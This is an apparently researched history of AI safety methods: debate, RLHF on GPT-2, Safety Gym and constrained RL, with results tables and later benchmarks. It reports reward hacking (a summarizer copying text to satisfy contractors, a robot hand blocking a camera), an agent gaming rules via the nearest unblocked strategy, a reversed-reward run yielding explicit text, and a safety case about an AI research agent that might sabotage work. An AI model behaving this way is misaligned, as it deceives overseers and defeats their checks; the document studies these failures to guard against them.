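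In the paper's example, the question is again where to go on vacation. An agent called Alice proposes Alaska, and another called Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them can say nothing more that would change the judge's mind.

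Each agent does best by going straight to the strongest objection, so the two never have to compare beaches or prices. If both are good at the game, the judge can treat a single line of argument as evidence of how all the others would have turned out. This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

They support the idea with complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. They model the judge as a program that can do only a reasonable amount of work. If one agent proposes answers, the judge can settle questions whose answers are easy to check. With two perfect debaters and enough turns, it can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than the class of problems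 whose answers are easy to check.

For example, suppose Alice claims that there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are 78,498. She also has to say how many of them are below 500,000. Her count must be wrong for at least one half of the range, so Bob picks a half where it is wrong, and she has to split that half and give counts again. After about 20 rounds, they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

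To choose the right half, Bob has to know the correct counts, and finding them might take an impractical amount of work if the numbers were much larger. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) identified this general weakness in the original theory in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. They designed new forms of debate in which an honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against a liar who uses exponentially more.

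Amplification can also solve any problem in PSPACE in theory, but debate can take fewer steps. With amplification, a person who can compare only two vacation destinations at a time would need ten levels of comparisons to find the best of 1,024. In a debate, Alice names the best destination she can find, Bob names a better one if there is one, and the person compares those two.

Irving and his coauthors tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, and one argued for the correct digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a neural network trained to recognize digits from a few random pixels. The debaters could not lie about a pixel's value, but they could choose misleading pixels. The table shows how often the correct digit won.

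| Pixels revealed | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar must choose a digit first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In the last column, the honest debater got credit for an image only by beating all nine possible lies. Making the liar commit to one digit at the start helped the honest debater a lot, because the liar could no longer switch to whichever wrong digit best fit the pixels. The lies that still worked mostly involved 8s and 9s. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink on them, so the honest one couldn't point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink.

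The debaters were not trained. Instead, a search program chose each move after trying 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows roughly what happens when both sides play very well. It did not test whether training would produce debaters this good. The judge was also a network that classifies digits, so it had no prejudices that a dishonest debater could exploit.

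Irving described another problem in his slides, for which he had no satisfactory solution. Suppose Alice argues that black swans do not exist, because Bob would have found one if they did. Bob's failure to find one is good evidence only if he is very capable, and the judge may not know whether he is.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what it would take to rely on debate in practice. It considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Developers would have to show that the agent had become good at debate, that good debating made it mostly honest, that it would stay honest while in use, and that its work could tolerate some errors. The sketch also lists the open research problems that would have to be solved first.

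### The case for hiring social scientists

Debate and amplification get their training signal from people, who have biases and limited patience. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell argued that debate could magnify either the strengths or the weaknesses of a judge. Judges willing to correct a bias once someone points it out could reach conclusions they otherwise couldn't, while judges who enjoy hearing their biases confirmed would train the debaters to confirm them.

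They guessed that debate would work above some threshold of ability and fail below it, and they didn't know which side people were on. In his April slides, Irving suggested that people might be close to the threshold, because life evolved slowly for about four billion years and then humans took over the world within roughly 70,000 years, as if they had just crossed some threshold in reasoning. That is a thin basis for a safety method, and Irving evidently recognized this, since he went on to discuss how to widen the margin. He hoped that good enough judges could align AI systems "all the way to safe superintelligence".

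Language models in early 2019 could not hold a serious debate, so Irving and Askell proposed studying judges in debates between people. The experimenters would need to know the right answer, the debaters would need to know more than the judge, and the judge would need some facts to check. The debaters should also have no human "tells", such as a liar's hesitation, because an AI system might not have them.

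The researchers had tried debate informally. In one game, two debaters could see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel revealed by each debater. The honest debater usually won. But in a debate between experts on a question in theoretical computer science, even the layperson who had been present throughout picked the dishonest debater. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater hadn't noticed. Letting a judge ask questions solved this problem in the next debate.

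Other proposals came from research in social science. Some amateurs are consistently better than professionals at forecasting world events, and brief training improves most people's forecasts, so it might be possible to find or train "superjudges". Another experiment could test whether a few steps of debate make people less likely to reject a résumé because of the applicant's name.

OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) announced that the company was hiring social scientists to do this research full time. Research on the subject has continued, and *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) argues that human biases undermine debate.

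### Human preferences and GPT-2

In September 2019, the team applied the 2017 preference method to language. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and six colleagues, including Christiano, Irving and Amodei, trained a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model, with 774 million parameters. They wrote in OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) that they wanted to bring safety techniques closer to "machines talking to humans", which amplification and debate would both require.

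The model had four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a book, one in a positive and happy style and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize Reddit posts and news articles. Contractors read four outputs at a time and picked the best. A reward model learned to predict their choices, using the 2017 formula extended from two options to four. The main models used 5,000 human choices for each style task and 60,000 for each summarization task.

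A language model that simply maximizes a learned reward soon produces nonsense that the reward model happens to like. Without a safeguard, one model wrote strings such as "easily easily easily!" Ziegler and his coauthors therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R = r − β ln(π/ρ)

Here r is the reward model's score for a piece of text, π is the probability that the new model gives the text, and ρ is the probability that the original model gave it. The setting β controls the size of the penalty. Suppose the new model is 1,000 times as likely as the original to write a particular summary. With β at 0.1, the value used for news articles, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 1,000, or 0.69. The summary's score has to be at least that much higher to make up for the penalty.

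For the two style tasks, the researchers set a target for the model's average drift from GPT-2 instead of using a fixed β. The program raised β when the model drifted too far and lowered it when the model stayed too close. This is much like the Lagrangian method in constrained RL, and Ziegler and his coauthors call it a constraint. But it limited drift, whereas a safe exploration researcher would have limited some measure of harm.

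On the style tasks, contractors preferred the new model's text to the original's 88% of the time for positive style and 86% for description. Using more than 5,000 choices did not clearly improve the results further.

Contractors preferred the model's summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news. The model achieved this mainly by copying from the source text. The table compares it with the original model, one trained on human-written summaries, and one trained on both human-written summaries and contractors' choices. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind for accuracy.

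| Model | New sentences, Reddit | New sentences, news | Accurate, Reddit | Accurate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 92% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 84% | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Trained on contractors' choices | 29% | 2.5% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Trained on both | 94% | 70% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Copying was partly a sensible strategy, because the instructions told contractors to penalize inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and a sentence copied from an article is usually true. The model also learned to skip greetings and other uninformative openings. Still, the contractors preferred the even cruder method of copying the first three sentences.

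The authors, however, thought that the human-written summaries were better. They concluded that many contractors were saving time by checking whether a summary had been copied. Two authors judging the same four outputs agreed on the best one about 60% of the time, while an author and a contractor agreed only about 40% of the time. The model had learned what the contractors rewarded, just as the simulated robot hand had learned to block the camera. Irving and Askell had raised this difficulty seven months earlier, and it had now appeared in a task far simpler than judging a debate.

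In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text people would like least. That would normally have led to gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the drift penalty, and the model continued to write fluent English. Contractors had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model soon wrote only that, even when the passage it had to continue was innocent.

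The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting contractors stop training, much as Toyota's factory workers can pull a cord to stop the production line. The single reward specified both what the model should do and what it should avoid, so one mistake reversed both. A separate limit on unwanted behavior might also have helped, if the error had not affected it.

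### How RLHF spread, and how Christiano judged it

Christiano eventually ran OpenAI's language model alignment team (Filan, 2021). OpenAI later used RLHF, with a team of 40 contractors, to make its much larger model GPT-3 follow written instructions. It then used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Other companies adopted the method for their own chatbots.

Researchers soon found ways to simplify the method. For the penalized reward that Ziegler and his coauthors used, the best possible model multiplies the original probability of each text by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses this relationship in reverse to calculate the reward from how much more likely a text has become. Developers can then train a language model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model or any RL. In the paper's experiments,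 this worked as well as or better than existing methods. In 2026, developers use human comparisons along with judgments from other AI models and problems whose answers a program can check.

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF between 2017 and 2020. He considered it the simplest plausible approach to alignment but expected simple versions to run into problems, because consequences are hard to evaluate and a treacherous turn could cause damage before anyone could respond. *Open problems and fundamental limitations of RLHF* quotes his description of RLHF as a "basic solution" that would make it easier to work on harder problems, such as debate.

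Christiano was not persuaded by arguments that RLHF research had done more harm than good. But he didn't think such research was automatically beneficial, or that all of it should be called alignment. He also thought RLHF mattered little to AI companies' profits, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well.

A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. The commenter estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. This overstates RLHF's role, because ChatGPT also had a newer underlying model and a free, simple interface. But even a modest share of that effect would be a serious harm to people who feared a race to AGI. How much it counts against the research depends on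 how soon someone else would have built a similar chatbot without it.

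## 2019: Safety Gym, a benchmark for safe exploration

OpenAI released Safety Gym on 21 November 2019, two months after the team published its experiments with GPT-2. Safety Gym is a set of simulated worlds in which a robot has to do a job without running into things. In the accompanying paper, Ray and colleagues proposed constrained RL as the standard way to pose the safe exploration problem, and Safety Gym as a common test for algorithms meant to solve it.

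Until then, research groups had mostly tested their methods on their own tasks and in their own ways. Achiam and his Berkeley colleagues had judged CPO by looking for spikes in learning curves, while Saunders and colleagues had counted catastrophes. This made it hard to tell which methods were most promising. Ray and colleagues also expected safe exploration to become more urgent. Most of RL's successes had depended on simulators, and people are hard to simulate, so agents that deal with people would probably have to learn in the real world. Ray and colleagues' examples of possible harm include damage to a power grid and false answers to questions about medical emergencies.

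In his thesis, Achiam names Alex Ray, Christy Dennison, Ethan Knight and Adam Stooke as colleagues from "the Safe Exploration team at OpenAI", so the team had at least five members, including him. Amodei coauthored the paper, but Achiam does not list him as a member. The team was presumably part of the Robustness subteam, whose subjects included safe exploration that April. The release announcement, OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), credits Dennison, Knight and Stooke with research and testing, and thanks Mira Murati, later OpenAI's chief technology officer, for supporting the project team.

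### Robots, tasks and things to avoid

Each Safety Gym environment combines a robot, a task and a set of things to avoid. There are three robots. Point slides around a flat surface and has one control for turning and one for driving. Car has two wheels with separate motors, so it has to coordinate them even to go straight. Doggo has four legs with three controls each, and has to learn to walk before it can do a task.

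Safety Gym also has three tasks: reaching a marked spot (Goal), pressing a highlighted button (Button), and pushing a box to a marked spot (Push). Each time the robot succeeds, a new target appears, and this repeats until the episode ends.

| Unsafe element | Description | What the robot must not do |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical effect | Enter it |
| Vase | A small, fragile block | Touch or move it |
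| Pillar | A large, fixed obstacle | Touch it |
| Button | A button that is not the current target | Press it |
| Gremlin | A moving object | Touch it |

The nine combinations of robot and task each come in three levels of difficulty. Level 0 has nothing to avoid, so its nine environments only test whether an algorithm can learn the task. Levels 1 and 2 contain the 18 constrained environments, and level 2 is much more crowded than level 1.

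The program rearranges the objects at random before every episode. With a fixed layout, an agent could memorize one safe route and appear safe without having learned to avoid anything. The sensors make the problem easier than it would be in reality. Each robot has a simplified form of lidar with separate readings for each kind of object, so it never has to identify a vase from a camera image.

### One episode

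In level 1 of the Goal task, for example, the Point robot moves around a floor with several hazards, one vase and a goal. At each of 1,000 steps, the policy receives the sensor readings and chooses two numbers between −1 and 1, one for turning and one for driving. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward and, in a separate record, a cost. The robot earns a small reward for getting closer to the goal and a larger one for reaching it. The cost is 1 if the robot did something unsafe during the step, and 0 otherwise.

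With invented numbers for the rewards, an episode might begin like this:

| Steps | What happens | Reward per step | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–59 | The robot drives toward the goal | 0.02 | 0 |
| 60–75 | It cuts through a hazard | 0.02 | 1 |
| 76–139 | It drives on and knocks the vase | 0.02 | 0 |
| 140 | It reaches the goal, and a new goal appears | 1.02 | 0 |

After 140 steps, the robot has a total reward of 3.8 and a total cost of 16. The shortcut through the hazard did not reduce the reward. Knocking the vase added no cost because level 1 of this task penalizes only hazards, but it would have added cost at level 2. If the robot keeps up this pace, it reaches seven goals by the end of the episode. If it also cuts through one more hazard for 16 steps, it finishes with a return of about 27 and a cost of 32.

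Safety Gym users set their own cost limit. Ray and colleagues used 25 in their experiments, so a policy with an average cost of 32 would exceed the limit however many goals it reached.

They also combined all the unsafe elements into a single constraint. A step therefore has a cost of 1 whether the robot brushes against a vase, drives into a gremlin, or does both. Safety Gym can record each kind of cost separately, so a researcher who cared more about collisions than about vases could set different limits.

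### Measuring harm during training

Ray and colleagues recommend three measures. Two describe the policy at the end of training: its average return per episode, and how far its average cost per episode exceeds the limit. The third is the cost rate, which covers every step the agent has ever taken:

cost rate = total cost during training / total number of steps

They include the third measure because safe exploration is about what happens while the agent learns. A robot that hits people for a month before it learns to be safe has not explored safely. They count all costs, including those within the limit, because they reason that equal totals usually mean equal risk.

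With a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, a run whose average episode just meets the limit has a cost rate of 0.025. Ray and colleagues trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, so at that rate Point and Car would each take 250,000 unsafe steps and Doggo 2.5 million. Nobody would accept that many from a real robot near people. Ray and colleagues recognized a basic problem with standard algorithms, which discard old data after each update and so have to keep having accidents to keep learning from them. The paper suggests trying algorithms that reuse old experience or learn a model of the world.

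The cost rate also has a weakness, which they acknowledge. If one run has a cost of 25 in every episode and another alternates between 0 and 50, both have a cost rate of 0.025, although the second is less stable. A long run can also hide a bad start. Suppose an agent averages a cost of 100 for its first 1,000 episodes and 10 after that. Its cost rate is 0.055 after 2,000 episodes, more than twice the target, but falls to 0.019 after 10,000 episodes, which is below the target.

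### The results

Ray and colleagues tested five algorithms. Two of them, TRPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), do not take the cost into account. PPO is a simpler relative of TRPO that Schulman and four colleagues had introduced in 2017. Two others, PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, add an adjustable penalty for cost. The fifth was CPO. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm three times in each of the 18 constrained environments, for a total of about 11 billion simulated steps.

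Rewards and costs vary a lot between environments, so they divided each score by unconstrained PPO's score in the same environment before averaging. They defined a violation as the amount by which an algorithm's cost exceeded the limit of 25, or 0 if the cost was below the limit, and divided it by PPO's violation.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 | 1 | 1 |
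| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

PPO's scores are 1 by definition. TRPO earned slightly more reward than PPO and broke the limit by slightly more. These two rows show that reward and safety conflict in these environments, because both agents pursued reward alone and both broke the limit.

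PPO-Lagrangian got about a quarter of PPO's reward and almost eliminated the violation. TRPO-Lagrangian got about a third and came even closer to the limit. In an environment where PPO had an average cost of 125, a violation of 0.018 would mean a cost of about 27. Small violations like these are partly noise, since an algorithm that is slightly above the limit in one run and slightly below it in the next still has a positive average violation.

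CPO earned more than three quarters of PPO's reward, but it also had more than half of PPO's constraint violation. In the same environment, CPO's cost would be about 84, more than three times the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below any agent that meets it, so CPO's higher return can't raise it above an agent that meets the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian has a higher return than PPO-Lagrangian but also a higher cost rate, so neither clearly beats the other.

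A return of 1 is not a realistic target for a safe agent, because PPO earned some of its reward by driving through hazards. Nobody knows the highest return a safe policy could achieve, so the table can't show how much of the missing reward is due to the safety constraint and how much to poor learning. The results for individual robots suggest that both contributed. With Point, TRPO-Lagrangian earned 0.565 of PPO's reward while almost meeting the limit. With Doggo, it earned 0.054, and PPO-Lagrangian earned nothing. A robot that makes no progress can easily stay within a cost limit. Doggo could learn to walk without a constraint, but none of the algorithms taught it to walk and be careful at the same time.

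### Why CPO did worse than simpler methods

This reversed the result of the 2017 paper, in which CPO controlled costs better than a Lagrangian method. OpenAI acknowledged in the announcement that the new experiments were "overturning a previous result in the field", but did not mention that Achiam, who co-wrote the announcement, had produced that result.

CPO relies on a prediction of each new policy's cost, but the theory behind CPO does not guarantee that this prediction is accurate. Achiam reports in his thesis that the predicted cost stayed within the limit but the actual cost did not, so he concluded that the predictions were poor.

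Lagrangian methods also rely on approximations, but they can correct for the errors. If the measured cost stays above the limit, the penalty keeps rising until the cost comes down. CPO calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, which had been its advantage in 2017. But if its predictions consistently underestimate the cost, the penalty doesn't build up to compensate. This probably explains much of the difference.

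The predictions may also have been noisier than before. For Point and Car, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, each with a different layout. The ant in the 2017 experiments had 200 episodes per update. Ray and colleagues also left out the safety margin that had improved CPO's results in 2017. The Lagrangian methods had no margin either, so the comparison was fair, but it did not test CPO exactly as Achiam and his Berkeley colleagues had first used it. Ray and colleagues tuned every algorithm by hand and warned readers not to treat the scores as the best each algorithm could achieve.

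### Damping the penalty

Lagrangian methods had performed best, but the cost still often swung above and below the limit during training, a fault that CPO was meant to fix. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduced the swings by changing how the penalty responds to the cost.

A Lagrangian method combines reward and cost in one formula, in which λ is the penalty per unit of cost and d is the limit:

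L = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The training algorithm adjusts the policy to increase L and adjusts λ to decrease it. In practice, this means adding a multiple of the excess cost to λ after each batch of data, without letting λ fall below zero:

λ ← max(0, λ + K_I × (J_C − d))

K_I sets how fast the penalty changes. Engineers call this kind of rule integral control, because the response depends on the accumulated error. A thermostat that worked this way would keep turning the heating up as long as the room was cold, and would start turning it down only once the room was too warm. The penalty likewise keeps growing until the cost falls back to the limit. By then the penalty is too large and pushes the cost well below the limit, so the penalty shrinks until the cost rises again.

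Stooke and colleagues show that the policy and the penalty together behave like a weight on a spring, with some friction that may or may not be enough to stop the swinging. They add two terms from the PID controller (the letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative), one of the most widely used devices in engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise)

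The excess is J_C − d, which is negative when the cost is below the limit. The accumulated excess is its running total, which can't fall below zero. The recent rise is the increase in cost since an earlier update, or zero if the cost has fallen. The proportional term acts like extra friction. The derivative term raises the penalty when the cost is climbing, even if it is still below the limit.

The next table compares the two rules for the same series of costs, with a limit of 25, K_I = 0.01, and K_P = K_D = 0.02. The cost before the first update is 15, and the accumulated excess starts at zero.

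| Update | Cost | Penalty, integral only | Penalty, PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 35 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The integral penalty is still at its highest at update 5, when the cost has already fallen back to the limit, and it is almost as high at update 6, when the robot is more cautious than necessary. The PID penalty starts to rise before the cost exceeds the limit, peaks when the cost does, and then falls quickly. In real training, the two methods would also produce different costs, because the policy would respond to the penalty.

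The integral term is still necessary. When the cost is steady and exactly at the limit, the other two terms are zero, but the agent needs a penalty to keep the cost there. For the warehouse robot with the fast and slow routes, that penalty was 0.8.

Stooke and colleagues added their controller to PPO and tested it in four Safety Gym environments. In a Doggo environment with buttons and gremlins, the cost swung throughout training under the ordinary method, and the proportional term damped the swings while the reward stayed good. In all four environments, the proportional term reduced violations over a wide range of values for K_I, so K_I would need less precise tuning. Raising K_I on its own could also remove the swings, but the penalty then jumped between extremes and the agent earned less reward. In one test, the researchers raised the cost limit from 10 to 35 partway through training,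 and the derivative term made the cost climb to the new limit more gradually and overshoot it less.

Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change the best policy, but the penalty has to be 10 times larger to have the same effect. To correct for this, they also rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then went almost identically when they made the rewards 10 times larger or smaller.

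The paper describes its results on four of the 18 environments as a new state of the art for Safety Gym. Some of the limits were much looser than the original 25. In the Doggo environment with buttons, the limit was 200, which allows the robot to do something unsafe on one step in five.

Stooke and colleagues also measured harm during training differently. They added up only the cost above the limit, an approach Ray and colleagues had argued against a few months earlier. Achiam was an author of both papers. The new measure fixes the weakness in the cost rate, because a run that alternates between 0 and 50 now scores worse than one that stays at 25. But it excludes all harm within the limit, a serious omission when the limit is 200.

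### What became of Safety Gym

A 2022 survey, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, calls Safety Gym one of the most popular public benchmarks for safe RL. OpenAI stopped maintaining it, though. A copy of the project page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists its status as "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)" and dates the last change to April 2023.

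Safety Gym depended on software that had already been neglected. It used the interface of Gym, OpenAI's general toolkit for RL. Gym had no maintenance at all by late 2020, according to the Farama Foundation, the non-profit whose founders took it over in early 2021. Safety Gym also needed mujoco-py to connect to its physics simulator, and support for mujoco-py ended after 2021.

Other groups built replacements with different aims. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare RL with methods from control engineering, and let users add disturbances to a robot's controls, sensors and physical properties. *Concrete Problems* had cited earlier work by one of them, Angela Schoellig, on keeping a safety score within limits. Sven Gronauer's *Bullet-Safety-Gym* used a different physics simulator and added more robots. Gronauer evaluated agents on their cost but did not cover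 safe exploration during training, the part Ray and colleagues had cared about most. He later also archived the project and referred users to Safety-Gymnasium.

*Safety-Gymnasium*, from Peking University, is the most direct successor to Safety Gym. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the three original robots and added others, along with more realistic images, tasks for several agents, and a pair of robot hands that throw and catch a ball. They also released 16 algorithms and compared them across 54 environments. The table averages their results for four constrained algorithms and unconstrained PPO over 20 navigation tasks, many inherited from Safety Gym. A cost of 1 is exactly at the limit.

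| Algorithm | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 of 20 | 7.89 | 1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 14 of 20 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 8 of 20 | 1.23 | 0.64 |
| PPO with PID penalty | 9 of 20 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| CPO | 8 of 20 | 1.32 | 0.67 |

CPO looks much better here than it did in 2019, and about as good as TRPO-Lagrangian. Some of its failure in 2019 may have come from OpenAI's code. Ji and colleagues compared their version of CPO with the one OpenAI had released in four navigation tasks. OpenAI's version had costs between 2 and 3.7 times the limit, and Ji and colleagues' version had costs between 1.1 and 1.8 times the limit, so neither met the limit in any task. OpenAI's TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in three of the tasks and exceeded it by 4% in the other.

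CPO stayed within the cost limit on all six tasks in which robots had to run without exceeding a speed limit. These tasks had less randomness than the navigation tasks, which fits the idea that random layouts made CPO's predictions worse. Ji and colleagues also found that CPO's cost fluctuated less during training than PPO-Lagrangian's, one of the advantages Achiam and his Berkeley colleagues had originally reported.

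At the end of training, the PID method met the limit in fewer tasks than ordinary PPO-Lagrangian and earned slightly less reward. But it was designed to prevent swings during training, and Ji and colleagues found that it spent less of its training far above the limit. It has also become a standard tool. OmniSafe, a software library for safe RL, includes it, though the documentation credits it to the researchers who developed CPO, only two of whom worked on the PID method.

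Zhao, Sun and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the benchmark *GUARD* (2023) on Safety Gym's code. They thought Safety Gym's robots and tasks were too limited, so they added drones, robot arms, more realistic collisions and tasks such as chasing a moving target. They also based all eight of their algorithms on the same version of TRPO, so that differences in the results would come from how each one handles safety. Safety Gym's comparison of PPO-Lagrangian with CPO lacked that control, because the two also learn from rewards in different ways.

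All of these benchmarks run in simulation, and Ji and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not carry over to real machines. In his thesis, Achiam wrote that Safety Gym could show whether a learning method was well designed but not whether a system was safe to deploy, because the benchmark's hazards were "crude representations" of those in robotics. He added that even the best constrained RL algorithm could not make a system give reliable medical advice unless someone first collected correct medical data and worked out how to test the answers.

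## 2019 to 2026: the argument over whether constraints help with alignment

The Safety Gym paper includes a section on critiques of constrained RL because many people working on AI safety doubted that constraints were a key part of safety. Ray and colleagues attribute this doubt to alignment, which they call a central concern for advanced RL systems and especially for AGI.

The critique of constrained RL is that a designer can get a cost function wrong as easily as a reward function. The boat in CoastRunners went in circles because of a bad reward function, and a constrained agent needs a reward function and usually at least one cost function. On this view, constrained RL is "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it".

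Suppose a warehouse robot incurs a cost of 1 whenever its bumper touches a person. It may learn to clear a busy aisle by pushing people aside with the parcel it carries. If the designer adds a cost for contact with the parcel, the robot may drive straight at people and stop just short of them, so they jump out of the way. Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. When a rule forbids a behavior that earns high reward, the agent finds the most similar behavior that the rule allows. The warehouse robot never exceeds its cost limit, so it would do well on all of Safety Gym's measures.

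Much alignment research therefore tried to learn people's preferences from data instead of using hand-written rules. Ray and colleagues' examples include the OpenAI team's own papers on human preferences, amplification and debate.

### Learning what not to do

Ray and colleagues reply that constraints are compatible with learning from people, since techniques for learning a reward function can also learn a cost function. This is mostly true. A researcher can ask people which of two clips is more dangerous instead of which is better. People would presumably object to a robot that shoves them with a parcel, even if nobody had thought of a rule against it.

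People also have to say whether a clip is acceptable, which the reply leaves out. Comparing clips shows only how their costs differ, and a limit on cost needs an absolute scale.

The paper's other claims are conjectures. One is that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s makes safety requirements easier to learn, because algorithms that exploit the structure of a problem generally need less data. If one clip shows the robot delivering quickly but brushing past a worker, and another shows it delivering slowly and keeping its distance, two careful people may disagree about which is better because they weigh speed against safety differently. They would probably agree about which is faster and which is safer. The division is less helpful for a robot lifeguard, whose task is to prevent the harm that a cost function would count.

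Another conjecture is that prohibitions carry over to new tasks better than rewards do. A reward function for assembling widgets is little help in assembling "doodads", but a rule against hitting people applies to both tasks. The conjecture is plausible for two factory jobs but less so for a robot that gives chest compressions, which has to press hard on somebody's chest. Even when the rule still applies, a cost model that learned it from videos of people standing in a factory might not recognize a patient lying in a hospital bed as a person.

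They also conjecture that constraints help agents meet safety requirements more reliably. This conjecture had the most support in 2019, because fixed penalties had failed badly in the CPO experiments and adjustable penalties had worked fairly well in Safety Gym. But those experiments tested only handwritten cost functions, not learned ones.

Ray and colleagues suggested two experiments to test the rest, but their paper carries out neither. The first is to train an agent in Safety Gym and then change its task but not its safety requirements, to see whether it keeps behaving safely while it learns the new task. The second is to hide the cost function and have the agent learn it from people.

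It also explains why safety should be a limit and not just one goal among several. A safety requirement can usually be fully met, and going further does not make the system usefully safer. This fits a rule about how close a robot may come to a wall, but it fits injuries badly because fewer injuries are always better.

### How alignment researchers received it

Alignment researchers who commented on Safety Gym over the next few months mostly liked it. One reviewer was glad to have a clearly defined problem and expected OpenAI's prestige to attract other machine learning researchers. The reviewer repeated the critique that constraints might only move the difficulty from the reward function to the cost function. The reviewer was still somewhat optimistic, because people often think in terms of limits and seldom in terms of exact trade-offs.

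Other alignment researchers doubted that constrained reinforcement learning had much to do with their main worry, which was a system that understands what people don't want and does it anyway because it has different goals. Safety Gym's robots, by contrast, caused harm because they had not yet learned what to avoid. Another objection was that an agent without outside help has to break the rules before it can learn them.

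MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020) pointed readers to two posts by Evan Hubinger on what safe exploration means. The discussion around them raised a problem that Safety Gym did not cover. An agent has a reason to explore if that helps it achieve its current goal, but no reason to look for evidence that the goal is wrong. If designers want a robot to reach the exit of a maze but it learns to seek green arrows instead, it will get better at finding the arrows. Adding a constraint against hitting the walls would make it move more carefully, but it would still seek the arrows.

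Some participants also thought of constraints as part of the objective, written in a different form. If they are right, the critics and the Safety Gym team disagreed less than they seemed to, because constrained RL is then partly a way to specify what people want. How well it does this depends on how well people can supply the costs.

### The case for ordinary safety engineering

In the closing chapter of his 2021 thesis, Achiam wrote that, in his experience, most AI safety researchers knew little about how nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineers keep systems safe. Those engineers share a vocabulary that can be applied to the warehouse robot.

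| Term | Meaning | Warehouse example | Place in constrained RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Harm that actually happens | A worker breaks a leg | None |
| Hazard | A condition likely to lead to a loss if nobody controls it | The robot moves fast close to a person | A cost of 1 per step |
| Risk | How severe and how frequent an incident is | One broken leg in ten years | The reason for choosing a particular limit |
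| Safety requirement | What must hold for the risk to count as controlled | No more than 25 such steps per shift | The cost limit |

Engineers also schedule safety work throughout a project, looking for hazards early, reviewing safety before major decisions and checking the finished system against its requirements. They treat safety as a property of the whole system, because parts that each work properly can interact badly. For example, the warehouse robot might correctly slow down near people, while a scheduling program reacts to the resulting late deliveries by sending more robots into the same aisle.

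Achiam said these practices came from decades of trial and error and were "written in blood". He thought some people worried about alignment had wrongly concluded that none of the old methods of specification would apply because it is hard to specify an AI system's behavior correctly. He wrote that few people held this view outright, but that weaker versions were common. He expected the field to waste effort reinventing existing methods and to suffer preventable accidents in the meantime.

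As a remedy, he proposed what he called safety infrastructure, meaning standard hazard analyses, datasets and tests for each area in which people use AI. He considered constrained RL a partial step toward this because it makes the safety requirements explicit. Ray and colleagues had already appealed to the same tradition, citing NASA's safety requirements and a handbook on system safety. The thesis ends with a hopeful paragraph about building this infrastructure. Achiam wrote that paragraph with GPT-3 and credited the model as its coauthor.

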